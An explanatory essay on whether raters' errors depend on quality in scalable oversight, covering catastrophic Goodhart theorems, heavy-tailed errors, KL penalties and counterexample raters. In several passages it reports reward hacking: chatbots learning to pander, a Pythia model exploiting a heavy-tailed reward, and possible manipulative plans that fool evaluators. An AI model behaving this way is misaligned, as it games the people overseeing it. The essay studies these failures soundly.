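# When a Rater's Errors Depend on the Quality of What Is Rated: Independence Assumptions in Scalable Oversight

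## What does it mean for a rating's error to depend on quality?

Companies that build AI systems rely heavily on ratings. A person or another AI model scores the system's outputs, and the developer keeps the high-scoring ones or trains the system to produce more like them. Every score contains some error. Many reassuring results about this practice assume that the error has nothing to do with how good the output really is, which statisticians call independence. This assumption is hardest to defend in scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that tries to let people supervise work they could not reliably judge without help.

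Suppose a reviewer has to choose between two plans for making a new AI model safer. The short plan, which fits on one page, is to run the existing safety tests again on separate machines and delay the release if the results disagree. The reviewer works through it in an hour and gives it 6 points, when its true worth is 5. The long plan runs to ninety pages. It replaces the monitoring software, retrains the model and reorganises the team that handles incidents, and each part depends on the others. The reviewer understands perhaps a third of it, likes that part, and gives the plan 12 points. But the long plan would do serious harm, and its true worth is −10. The reviewer picks it after overrating it by 22 points and the short plan by 1. The long plan's many connected parts gave it large effects and also made it hard to check.

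True quality, V, is how good an output or plan is by the standard the chooser cares about. The rating, U, is the score the evaluator gives it. The rating error is X = U − V, so U = V + X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same letters and describes optimising U as a mix of desirable optimisation for V and undesirable optimisation for X.

Subtracting V from U makes sense only if they share a scale, and the choice of scale matters. A rater who always gives exactly half the true quality has an error of −V/2, which depends completely on quality, yet the rater still ranks every plan correctly. Dependence does harm only when it changes which output is rated highest.

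### How a rating selects

The simplest way to use a rating is to accept anything with U at or above a threshold t, and to raise t to be more selective. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from this kind of selection.

In best-of-n, a model produces n answers to the same request and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the answer with quality 0.90. If the judge instead gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

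Training on ratings changes the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Then they adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score well with the reward model. Here U is the reward model's score, so X includes both the human judges' mistakes and the reward model's own.

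Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n does.

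Selection pressure is how strongly any of these methods favours high ratings. When it weakens or reverses the link between rating and quality, the result is called a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The worst version is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward.

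Scalable oversight tries to shrink X where an unaided person's X is largest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the main methods, which include adversarial protocols between AI systems, AI feedback guided by written principles, and splitting a hard evaluation into parts that people can judge. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

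### Independent, unbiased, uncorrelated

Independence is the most demanding of these three properties, which people often confuse. It means that the error X has the same distribution, including its average, spread and extremes, at every level of quality V. If a reviewer errs by +1 or −1 with equal chance on worthless plans, the same must hold on brilliant ones. An error of exactly +3 on every plan is also independent of quality, and it leaves the ranking unchanged.

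An unbiased rater's error averages zero at every level of true quality, or E[X | V = v] = 0 for every v. The spread of the errors can still vary with quality. The rater may be off by 1 point on poor plans and by 50 on good ones, as long as the overestimates and underestimates cancel within each group.

Zero correlation is a weaker condition still. It requires only that X have no linear trend with V across all plans. Suppose plans of quality −1, 0 and +1 are equally common and have errors of +1, −2 and +1. The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with quality, but the ratings are 0, −2 and +2, so the bad plan is rated higher than the mediocre one.

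If a rater's errors are independent of quality and average zero, then they are unbiased, meaning they average zero at every level of quality. Unbiased errors are also uncorrelated with quality. Neither implication holds in reverse, so if an audit finds that a rater's errors average zero overall, or are uncorrelated with quality, they may still depend on quality.

### Three ways for error to depend on quality

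The average error can shift with quality. Suppose a rater is too kind to weak plans and too harsh on strong ones:

- Quality 2, average error +6: average rating 8.
- Quality 10, average error −4: average rating 6.

The order reverses because the average error falls by more than one point for each point of quality. If it fell by less than one point, the average ratings would be closer together but in the correct order. Any capped scale causes some of this compression, since a plan worth 50 on a scale that stops at 10 must have an error of −40 or lower.

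Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) point out in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that earlier general treatments of Goodhart's law assumed independence. They drop this assumption and analyze the case where quality V and error X are jointly normal with mean zero. If V has variance a, X has variance b, and their covariance is c, then the average error at quality v is (c/a)·v. When a is larger than b, the average quality of items rated above a high threshold t approaches t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 4 and b = 1, that is 0.71t when c = +1, 0.80t under independence, and t when c = −1.

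Errors that are negatively correlated with quality do best on this measure only because the score threshold is fixed. Best-of-n instead fixes the number of candidates, so its result depends on the correlation between U and V. That correlation is 0.94, 0.89 and 0.87 for the same three cases, which reverses the ranking. A positive covariance between error and quality exaggerates true differences between plans, which inflates the scores but also makes the better plan easier to identify despite the noise.

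The spread of the error can also change with quality while its average stays at zero. Here it shrinks as plans get better:

- Quality 2, error −6 or +6: rating −4 or 8.
- Quality 4, error −1 or +1: rating 3 or 5.

Only worse plans pass a bar of 6, even though the rater is unbiased at both quality levels. If the errors are swapped so that the better plans have the wide spread, the better plans score −2 or 10 and the worse ones score 1 or 3, so only better plans pass.

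Finally, a third factor can drive both quality and error. Complexity is the obvious candidate:

- Simple plans: quality −1 or +1, error −1 or +1.
- Complex plans: quality −10 or +10, error −30 or +30.

If every combination of quality and error within a group is equally likely, then error is independent of quality among simple plans and among complex plans. It is no longer independent when the groups are pooled, because a plan of quality 10 must be complex, so its error must be +30 or −30 points. A threshold of 15 passes only complex plans, half of them with quality +10 and half with quality −10. Someone who had tested the rater only on simple plans would have found errors of one point and would not have expected this result.

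Manheim and Garrabrant describe a related problem, an ignored shared cause, in which a metric and a goal correlate only because a third factor affects both. When that factor is held fixed, the correlation disappears. Landesberg measured a milder version, using GPT-5 to judge answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and stored reference scores as a stand-in for true quality. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because every model answers some prompts better than others. Best-of-4 selection chooses among answers to the same prompt, and with this judge it captured 21% of the gain over random choice that a perfect judge would have captured. Some of the loss came from ties, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds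 of pairs. When the judge compared two answers directly, the share captured in two-way choices rose from 21% to 61%.

### The 2023 model and its tails

The question in its present form dates to May 2023, when Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, considered getting alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) from an untrusted AI. They modeled this as sampling a random document and keeping it only if a human rates it highly. V is the true quality of the plan in the document, U is the human's rating, and X is the human's error. Whether this could work depends partly on whether judging such plans is much easier than writing them. Kwa and Thomas place John Wentworth on one side of that disagreement and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on the other. It also depends on how often very large errors occur.

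A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(sx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed. A value more than 4 standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 32,000 draws, and one more than 5 above occurs about once in 3.5 million. In a power law where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², for x of at least 1, values above 4 occur once in 16 draws, above 5 once in 25, and above 100 once in 10,000. The follow-up post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gives the log-normal as another example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

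The tails of two quantities determine how their sum gets large. If both are independent and standard normal, both exceeding 4 is roughly 800,000 times as likely as either one exceeding 8, so a very high total usually includes a good deal of each. With two independent power-law quantities, one of them exceeding 20 is about 50 times as likely as both exceeding 10, so a very high total usually comes mostly from one of them. If X has the heavy tail and V a much lighter one, the highest ratings are nearly all error, and Kwa and Thomas showed that in the limit, selecting for high ratings does not improve average quality. If X is sufficiently light-tailed and V has no ceiling, average quality keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

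Both results require the rating's error to be independent of quality, which is somewhat plausible as a first approximation. An optimistic tone or an impressive vocabulary can raise a plan's rating without making the plan better, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions chatbots that learn to pander to users' opinions when trained for approval. If flattery is equally common in good and bad answers, and sways the rater equally in both, the error it causes is independent of quality.

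In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas list independence between error and quality among the model's assumptions that fail in real life, along with the assumption that optimisation amounts to keeping whatever scores highly. In the paper that grew out of the post, Kwa and colleagues repeat that independence "seems to be violated in practice" and test it indirectly. The reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed. Under independence, true reward should then improve steadily, but Gao and colleagues had seen it fall under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues favour dependence as the explanation, though they allow that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

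The 2023 post gives a reason to expect dependence. More complicated or more heavily optimised plans tend to have larger effects on the world, which widens the spread of V, and they are harder to evaluate, which widens the spread of X. This is the third-factor pattern, with complexity as the factor. Kwa and Thomas add that some very good plans may instead be easier to evaluate, as with formal proofs, which a computer can check efficiently. But if the error is small only where quality is high, its spread shrinks as plans improve, and a bar can then accept only the worse plans, as the bar of 6 did in the earlier example. A proof checker also rejects bad proofs as reliably as it accepts good ones.

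## What does independence guarantee when we select for high ratings?

If the rater's error X is independent of quality V, selecting for high ratings never gives worse average quality than choosing at random. In symbols, E[V | X + V > t] ≥ E[V] for every threshold t. Kwa and Thomas set this as an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Fix the error at some value x. An item with that error passes the bar exactly when V > t − x.
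2. Because V and X are independent, the items with error x have the same mix of qualities as all items together. The bar removes the worst of them, and removing the lowest values from a group cannot lower its average. The items that pass therefore average at least E[V].
3. This is true for every x, so it is also true when we average over all values of x.

Suppose plans are worth −10, 0 or +10, equally often whatever the rater's error, and the passing rating is 5. Among plans with an error of −3, only those worth +10 pass. Among plans with an error of +8, those worth 0 and +10 pass, and their average worth is 5. With an error of +20, every plan passes, so the average is 0, the same as for a random choice, and no error can make it lower.

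Step 2 fails without independence. If an error of +22 occurs only on ninety-page plans worth −10, then every plan with that error is harmful, and there are no better plans with the same error for the bar to select.

The proof also covers best-of-n when the candidates are independent draws. A candidate wins only if its rating beats the highest of the other n − 1 ratings, which therefore acts as the bar.

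How reassuring this is depends on E[V], the average quality of candidates drawn at random from their source. In Kwa and Thomas's model, the candidates are strings of 10,000 random bits, which are nearly always harmless gibberish. A developer draws candidates from an AI model, so choosing at random means using the model as it was before any training on ratings. If that model's plans are worth −3 on average, independence guarantees only that the selected plans will average −3 or better.

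One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that "catastrophic" is too strong for ending up where one started, and that an AI company might take the result as proof that optimisation does no harm. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill while it learns a new one. Even so, according to the reply, a model no better aligned than its untrained version is already a bad outcome for a developer, and if the model is superintelligent, "random" might mean putting the world irreversibly into a random state.

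### Normal errors

The guarantee is only a lower bound, so harder selection need not give better results, although it does when quality and error are normally distributed. Let quality V have mean 0 and variance 1, and let error X have mean 0 and variance 4, so that the rating U = V + X has variance 5. For jointly normal quantities with mean zero, the expected quality of an item rated u is u·Cov(U, V)/Var(U). Independence makes Cov(U, V) equal to Var(V), which is 1, so the expected quality is u/5, which increases with the rating.

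An item rated 5 has an expected quality of 1 and an expected error of 4; for an item rated 10, these are 2 and 8. Most of a high rating is error, but each extra point of rating still adds a fifth of a point of expected quality. Best-of-n selection with this rater gives an average quality of 0.69 for n = 10, 1.12 for n = 100 and 1.45 for n = 1,000. With a perfect rater, the averages would be 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24, so the noisy rater gives 45% of the possible gain at each n.

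*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) looks instead at the correlation between rating and quality among the top-rated items. With normal errors, this correlation falls to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. In the example above, it is 0.45 among all items and about 0.15 among the top 1%. The average quality of the selected items still rises. The correlation falls because the top items have such similar ratings that the rating explains little of the remaining variation in quality.

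### Why the tail of the error matters

Now suppose that half of all plans are worth +1 and half are worth −1, with error still independent of quality. To reach the same rating, a bad plan needs two more points of error than a good one. If we select only plans with very high ratings, the fraction that are good depends on how much rarer the larger error is than the smaller one.

- If the error is normal, two extra points become ever more improbable as the bar rises, so bad plans disappear from the top.
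- If the error is exponential with mean 2, two extra points always divide the chance by about 2.7. Good plans outnumber bad ones by 2.7 to 1 however high the bar.
- If the error follows a power law, with a chance of 1/x² of exceeding x, good plans are ((t + 1)/(t − 1))² times as likely to pass as bad ones. That is 9 times at a bar of 2, 1.5 times at a bar of 10 and 1.04 times at a bar of 100.

The table gives the average true quality of the accepted plans. The normal error has a standard deviation of 2. The average would be 0 if plans were chosen at random and 1 if the rater were perfect.

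| Share accepted | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Top 10% | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Someone who compared these raters by accepting the top half would rank them in exactly the wrong order for selecting one plan in 10,000.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that the same three patterns hold whenever quality has a fixed range and error is independent of quality. As selection gets stricter, average quality approaches the top of the range with normal errors, reaches a plateau with two-sided exponential errors, and returns to the average of a random choice with heavy-tailed errors. They also show that stricter selection never lowers average quality, whatever the distribution of quality, if the error's density is log-concave, meaning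 that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and two-sided exponential errors both meet this condition.

When errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that rating and quality can become negatively correlated among the top-rated items. They suggest a rough lower limit of √(1/ρ² − 1) on the fraction selected, where ρ is the overall correlation between rating and quality. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

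### The two limit theorems

Quality may also have no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues give exact conditions for the two 2023 limit results, one for light-tailed error and one for heavy-tailed error. Both results require independence and a finite average quality.

The light-tailed theorem requires that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approach zero as t grows, which is slightly stronger than having tails lighter than any exponential. Average quality among accepted items then grows without limit as the bar rises. For any quality level c, items worth less than c need at least one more point of error to pass than items worth more than c + 1. That extra point becomes less and less likely as the bar rises. For a standard normal error, exceeding 5 is about a hundredth as likely as exceeding 4, and exceeding 10 is about one fifteen-thousandth as likely as exceeding 9. The share of accepted items worth less than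 c therefore approaches zero, whatever the value of c.

The heavy-tailed theorem has two conditions. First, X must be subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one huge error is enough to exceed it. Second, the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor, meaning that t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero for some p greater than 1. Under these conditions, the average quality of accepted items approaches E[V], the average without selection, as the acceptance threshold rises.

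The two main ways an item can pass a very high bar t are by being ordinary with a huge error, or by being extraordinary, with quality near t. Among ordinary items, a heavy-tailed error is almost as likely to exceed t + 1 as t − 1, so passing the bar is almost no evidence about quality. Extraordinary items could still raise the average quality of the items that pass, since each contributes about t, unless they are rarer than huge errors by more than a factor of t.

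For example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x². If the chance that quality exceeds x falls like 1/x⁴, the theorem applies. If it falls like 1/x^2.5, items of extraordinary quality contribute roughly √t to the average, so average quality grows with t. If the tail of V is heavier than the tail of X by the required margin, the theorem applies with error and quality swapped, and selection acts nearly entirely on quality.

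These results describe limits, and the decline can start at a small or large n. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536, mostly with errors half as spread out as quality. With normal errors, average quality kept rising. They also tried heavy-tailed errors, drawn from either a log-normal distribution or Student's t, which is bell-shaped with power-law tails. In five of the six combinations with heavy-tailed errors, average quality rose and then began to fall at an n of around 100 or 1,000.

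Gui and colleagues ran a similar simulation up to n = 512. The heavier-tailed Student's t errors produced a decline at all six correlations they tried, though higher correlations delayed and weakened it. The lightest-tailed of these errors, with 30 degrees of freedom, produced no decline by n = 512, although the paper's theorem implies that one must eventually occur. A test with n candidates therefore cannot rule out a decline at some larger n.

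### Training with a KL penalty

The KL penalty depends on how training changes the probability of each output. If the base model produces output x with probability Q(x) and the trained model produces it with probability P(x), the divergence is the sum of P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the trained model often produces outputs that the base model almost never would. Training maximises the average rating minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the base model.

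Developers hope that the penalty keeps the model among outputs that the reward model rates accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that it cannot ensure this when the error is heavy-tailed. Under the earlier 1/x² power law, errors above 1,000 occur in one output in a million and average 2,000. A trained model that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average rating by about 20 points, at a divergence of about 0.08. Errors above one million occur in one output in a trillion and average two million. A model that produces those once in 100,000 outputs gains the same 20 points at a divergence of about 0.00015. Still larger errors give the same gain at even lower divergence, so for any average rating, some model reaches it with almost no divergence. If ratings instead followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 20 would take a divergence of at least 200.

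If quality is light-tailed, a model this close to the base model cannot be much better on average, and its average quality returns to the base model's level as the divergence goes to zero. Ratings can therefore rise without limit while average quality ends up where it began. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It could be hard to notice, because someone who read a thousand outputs of the model that misbehaves once in 100,000 would probably see nothing odd.

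The paper has six theorems. The first three establish the failure of the KL penalty, and they hold however error depends on quality. The fourth shows that the average quality of the optimal model grows without limit as β shrinks to zero, provided that quality and error are independent and light-tailed, quality has no ceiling, and ratings are continuously distributed. The fifth and sixth are the heavy-tailed and light-tailed theorems about selection with a bar. The last three all assume independence, so without it the first three still hold, but the fourth and sixth no longer guarantee unlimited quality.

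The warning concerns models that exist in principle but that training might not find. Kwa and colleagues think rating and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could allow quality to grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds divergence at a fixed target, because a model can then stay on target while producing some answers with more extreme rating errors, by letting the quality of its other answers fall back towards the base model's.

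They tried this with Pythia 1B, a small language model, and a divergence target of 0.5. They added an artificial heavy-tailed error to the reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later it wrote little else, and its reward passed one billion. They point out that capping large rewards would have prevented this, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

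### The tails of real reward models

Whether the theorems are good or bad news for current systems depends on the tail of X, which nobody can observe without knowing V. Kwa and colleagues instead measured the tail of U in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha.

- The Pythia reward model scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens (words or word fragments). Its scores looked approximately normal.
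- Starling scored 30,000 such strings too. Its scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the plots fitted either a light or a heavy tail.
- Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. Those scores looked approximately normal.

They give more weight to the chatbot's texts, since a chatbot is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens.

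Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling scores unusually highly. The best string they found was extremely improbable under Llama. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence when n is about 1.7 million. If the tail were heavy, a model could gain large rewards at a much smaller divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

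If error is independent of quality, a light tail in the ratings implies a light upper tail in the error, because a huge error on an ordinary item would produce a huge rating. Without independence, this inference fails. Suppose a rater gives every plan between 0 and 10 points, including a plan worth −1,000,000. The ratings have no extreme values, but the error on that plan is at least a million. Kwa and colleagues call it unusual for ratings to be light-tailed when quality and error are both heavy-tailed, and they do not expect it in practice. But it requires only that raters mistake some disastrous plans for ordinary ones, which is the worry about complex plans.

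Tail estimates are also easily distorted. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested them on scores from a toxicity classifier. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's input seemed to make the tail much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank by a factor of 30. In a second case, the scores looked heavy-tailed only because they could not exceed 1, and the heavy tail disappeared when Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a standard tail model nor checked whether their estimates stayed stable at different cut-offs. However, the misleading results Zhou found mostly made light tails look heavy, so they do not count against a finding of light tails.

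Later evidence is consistent with that finding. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined reward scores for various prompts and models, and found upper tails close to normal even where the rest of the distribution was skewed. Future rewards may have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades stocks and is rewarded for its profits, since financial returns are heavy-tailed.

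Light tails are not enough on their own. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that even with normally distributed scores, strong selection for high scores eventually chooses wrong answers if their scores are more widely spread than those of right answers. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gave a different reason to doubt independence: an expert may judge ordinary alignment proposals well and still misjudge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kwa and colleagues share the doubt and hope future work can relax the assumption, but they warn that the intuitively obvious ways of doing so make the theorems false.

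## Is it enough that the rater is right on average?

It is not enough for the rater to be right on average. An unbiased rater's overestimates and underestimates cancel at every level of quality, but they affect selection differently, because an underrated plan is rejected while an overrated plan may be chosen. The outcome therefore depends on which plans get the large overestimates, and the average error can be zero whichever plans those are.

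### A rater who is exact about the best plans

Kwa and colleagues use a counterexample in a footnote to show that independence can't be relaxed to require only that the rater be unbiased and that the errors be light-tailed at each level of quality. In their example, quality V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. On plans worth between −1 and 1, the rater's error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. On all other plans the rater is exactly right.

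This rater makes the same errors on ordinary plans as a rater whose error has variance 4 on every plan, and it makes none on the best sixth and the worst sixth. Yet as the bar rises, average quality grows without limit with the other rater, whose errors are independent of quality, but not with this one. The calculation for a bar t above 1 follows.

1. A plan can pass by being worth more than t, in which case the rater scores it correctly. For a bar of 6, about one plan in a billion does this.
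2. Otherwise it must be worth some v between −1 and 1 and have an error above t − v. For a bar of 6, about one plan in 785 does this, so nearly every plan that passes is an ordinary one.
3. Among ordinary plans, those worth v pass in proportion to how common they are, roughly e^(−v²/2), times the chance of a large enough error, roughly e^(−(t−v)²/8). Multiplying these and dropping the factor that is the same for every plan leaves e^(tv/4 − 5v²/8).
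4. As t grows, the term tv/4 dominates and favours the top of the range. Plans worth 1 are about 3 times as common as plans worth 0 among those that pass a bar of 6, and more than 80 times as common at a bar of 20.

Average quality therefore approaches 1, and the remaining gap is about 4/t at high bars. The footnote mistakenly gives the limit as 0, but its argument holds for any finite limit.

| Bar | Average quality, exact outside −1 to 1 | Average quality, independent error |
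|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.05 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

The more accurate rater does better at a bar of 1, as expected, but the less accurate one does better by the time the bar reaches 2.

The reversal happens because even good plans must be overrated to reach a very high rating. With independent errors, a plan worth 3 needs 3 points of error to pass a bar of 6, which happens about once in 15 times. A plan worth 0 needs 6 points, which happens about once in 740 times. The rater who is exact about good plans gives the plan worth 3 a rating of 3, so it fails, while the plan worth 0 still passes about once in 740 times. Selection under independence therefore works partly because the rater overrates good plans as much as ordinary ones. A developer who improved a rater's accuracy only on excellent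 work could make strong selection worse.

The limit of 1 is the top of the range where the rater is noisy. If that range ran from −2 to −1 instead, and the rater were exact everywhere else, plans rated above 6 would average about −1.3 in quality, while a random plan averages 0. The errors would still be normal and average zero at every level of quality.

### An unbiased rater who does worse than chance

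That loss is small and bounded, but *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives readers the exercise of constructing an unbiased rater for whom average quality falls without limit as the bar rises. Here is one solution.

Suppose a plan's quality v has density e^(−|v|)/2, so that good and bad plans are equally common and plans become exponentially rarer as |v| grows. The rater correctly scores every plan whose quality is 0 or more. When v is negative, the rater's error is +v² or −v² with equal probability. A plan of quality −6 therefore gets a rating of either 30 or −42.

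A good plan passes a bar of 20 only if it is worth more than 20, which is true of about one plan in a billion. A bad plan passes if the rater overrates it and v² − |v| exceeds 20, which requires a value below −5. About one plan in 600 meets both conditions. These plans are worth −6 on average, because the values beyond any point in an exponential distribution lie on average one unit past it. Only about one in 1.6 million of the plans that pass is good.

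| Bar | Share of all plans that pass | Share of passing plans that are harmful | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 16% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.4% | 91% | −3.0 |
| 12 | 0.5% | 99.9% | −5.0 |
| 20 | 0.2% | nearly 100% | −6.0 |

Only very bad plans have errors large enough to reach the top. The rater underrates very bad plans just as often and by just as much, but this does nothing to offset the harm, because those plans would have failed anyway. The rater is also perfect on every good plan, so an audit that used only good plans would find no errors at all. (The same pattern matters for work that is easy to verify only when it is correct.)

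The same thing can happen even when the errors have a standard deviation of at most 1 at every level of quality. Suppose the rater also scores most bad plans correctly. For a plan whose value v is −1 or less, the rater makes a mistake with probability 1/v⁴, which is once in 625 times for a plan worth −5. When the rater does make a mistake, the error is +v² or −v² with equal chance. The variance of the error is therefore v⁴ times 1/v⁴, which is 1.

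This rater is excellent under moderate selection. About one plan in 760 is rated above 6, and the average quality of those plans is +6.4. About one in 80,000 is rated above 12, with an average quality of −0.3, and about one in 640,000 is rated above 20, with an average of −5.6. A developer who tested best-of-n with several hundred candidates would see only the good results. Knowing the average and spread of the errors at each level of quality is therefore not enough, because the outcome also depends on how often very large errors fall on bad plans.

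### What would be enough?

Selection is guaranteed to be no worse than chance if, for the bar in use, better plans are at least as likely to pass as worse ones. The plans that pass are then at least as good, on average, as all the plans together, even if the rater is biased. The condition holds whenever the rater's errors are independent of plan quality, because a better plan needs less upward error to reach the same rating.

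Both raters above violate this condition. For the rater who is exact outside −1 to 1, a plan worth 0 sometimes passes a bar of 6 and a plan worth 5 never does. For the rater with errors of ±v², a plan worth −6 passes a bar of 20 half the time and a plan worth +10 never does. The condition has to hold at the bar the developer uses, and checking it at a low bar is little evidence that it holds at a high one.

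Economists have studied a similar question about single ratings, namely when an unbiased signal moves the expected value of something to a point between the old average and the signal. Many models assume that it does. In *Updating Toward the Signal*, Chambers and Healy prove that this holds if the distributions of the value and of the error are both symmetric and have a single peak.

That result can fail when errors vary with quality. The rater who is noisy only when quality is between −2 and −1 has a symmetric, single-peaked error at every level of quality, and quality is normally distributed. Even so, a rating of 6 lowers the expected quality of a plan from 0 to less than −1.

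Economists have also studied cutoffs. Lagziel and Lehrer showed that raising a cutoff can lower the average value of what passes. Chambers and Healy showed that an item with a lower signal can be at least as likely to exceed any given value as an item with a higher one. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) uses the second result to strengthen the first and extends it to exponential and power-law distributions. So a higher cutoff can lower the average value of what passes outside AI training too, even with common distributions.

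### When the rater's errors run against quality

People also call a rater "right on average" when its errors average zero over all plans but not at each level of quality. This condition is weaker, and the normal model from Majka and El-Mhamdi shows what can go wrong under it. In that model, quality has variance a, error has variance b, and their covariance is c.

Each extra point of rating changes expected quality by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The denominator is the variance of the rating, which is positive, so the sign of the change depends on a + c. If c is below −a, higher ratings indicate worse plans.

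With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25. A plan rated 4 then has an expected quality of −1 and an expected error of 5. The average error on a plan of quality v is −1.5v, so a plan of quality 2 gets an average rating of −1 and a plan of quality −2 gets +1. This might happen if careful plans listed their own risks, careless plans listed none, and the reviewer marked plans down for the risks they listed.

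The next table keeps a = 1 and b = 4 and varies only the covariance.

| Covariance c | Average error on a plan worth 2 | Expected quality of a plan rated 4 | Average quality, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +3 | 1.25 | 2.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −3 | −1.00 | −1.15 |

These five raters have the same average error and the same overall spread of errors. But the plan that one of them rates highest out of 1,000 is nearly 3 points better than a random plan, while the plan that another rates highest is more than a point worse.

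The slope can be negative only if the errors vary more than quality does, because the covariance cannot exceed √(ab) in size. In their main text, Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than the errors do (a > b), which rules out the reversal. Their appendix gives the same formula for every possible covariance. They conclude that dependence does not change the kind of Goodhart effect when quality and error are both light-tailed, but this is too general, because it fails when c is below −a.

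Errors that vary more than quality are not unusual. Landesberg tested a GPT-5 judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the reference scores among answers to the same prompt. If the judge's errors were independent of quality, their variance would be about 13 times that of quality. The correlation was still positive, so the judge tended to score better answers higher, but only weakly.

Kwa and colleagues suggest one way that errors could become negatively correlated with quality. Training a model to get high ratings may lead it to produce features that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike. They want reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that the highest-rated outputs are not also bad ones, but they leave open how to build them.

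### Strong, weak and benign

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible results of ever-stricter selection into four outcomes.

- **No Goodhart effect:** rating and quality stay positively correlated among the selected items, and average quality rises to its maximum, or without limit if it has none.
- **Benign:** that correlation shrinks to zero, but average quality still rises to its maximum.
- **Weak:** average quality stays below some level short of the maximum.
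- **Strong:** average quality falls to its minimum.

In the normal model, the outcome is benign when c is above −a and strong when c is below −a. In the benign case, the correlation between rating and quality among plans rated above a high bar t is approximately (a + c)·√(a + b + 2c) / (t·√(ab − c²)). As t rises, this correlation goes to zero, while average quality keeps growing.

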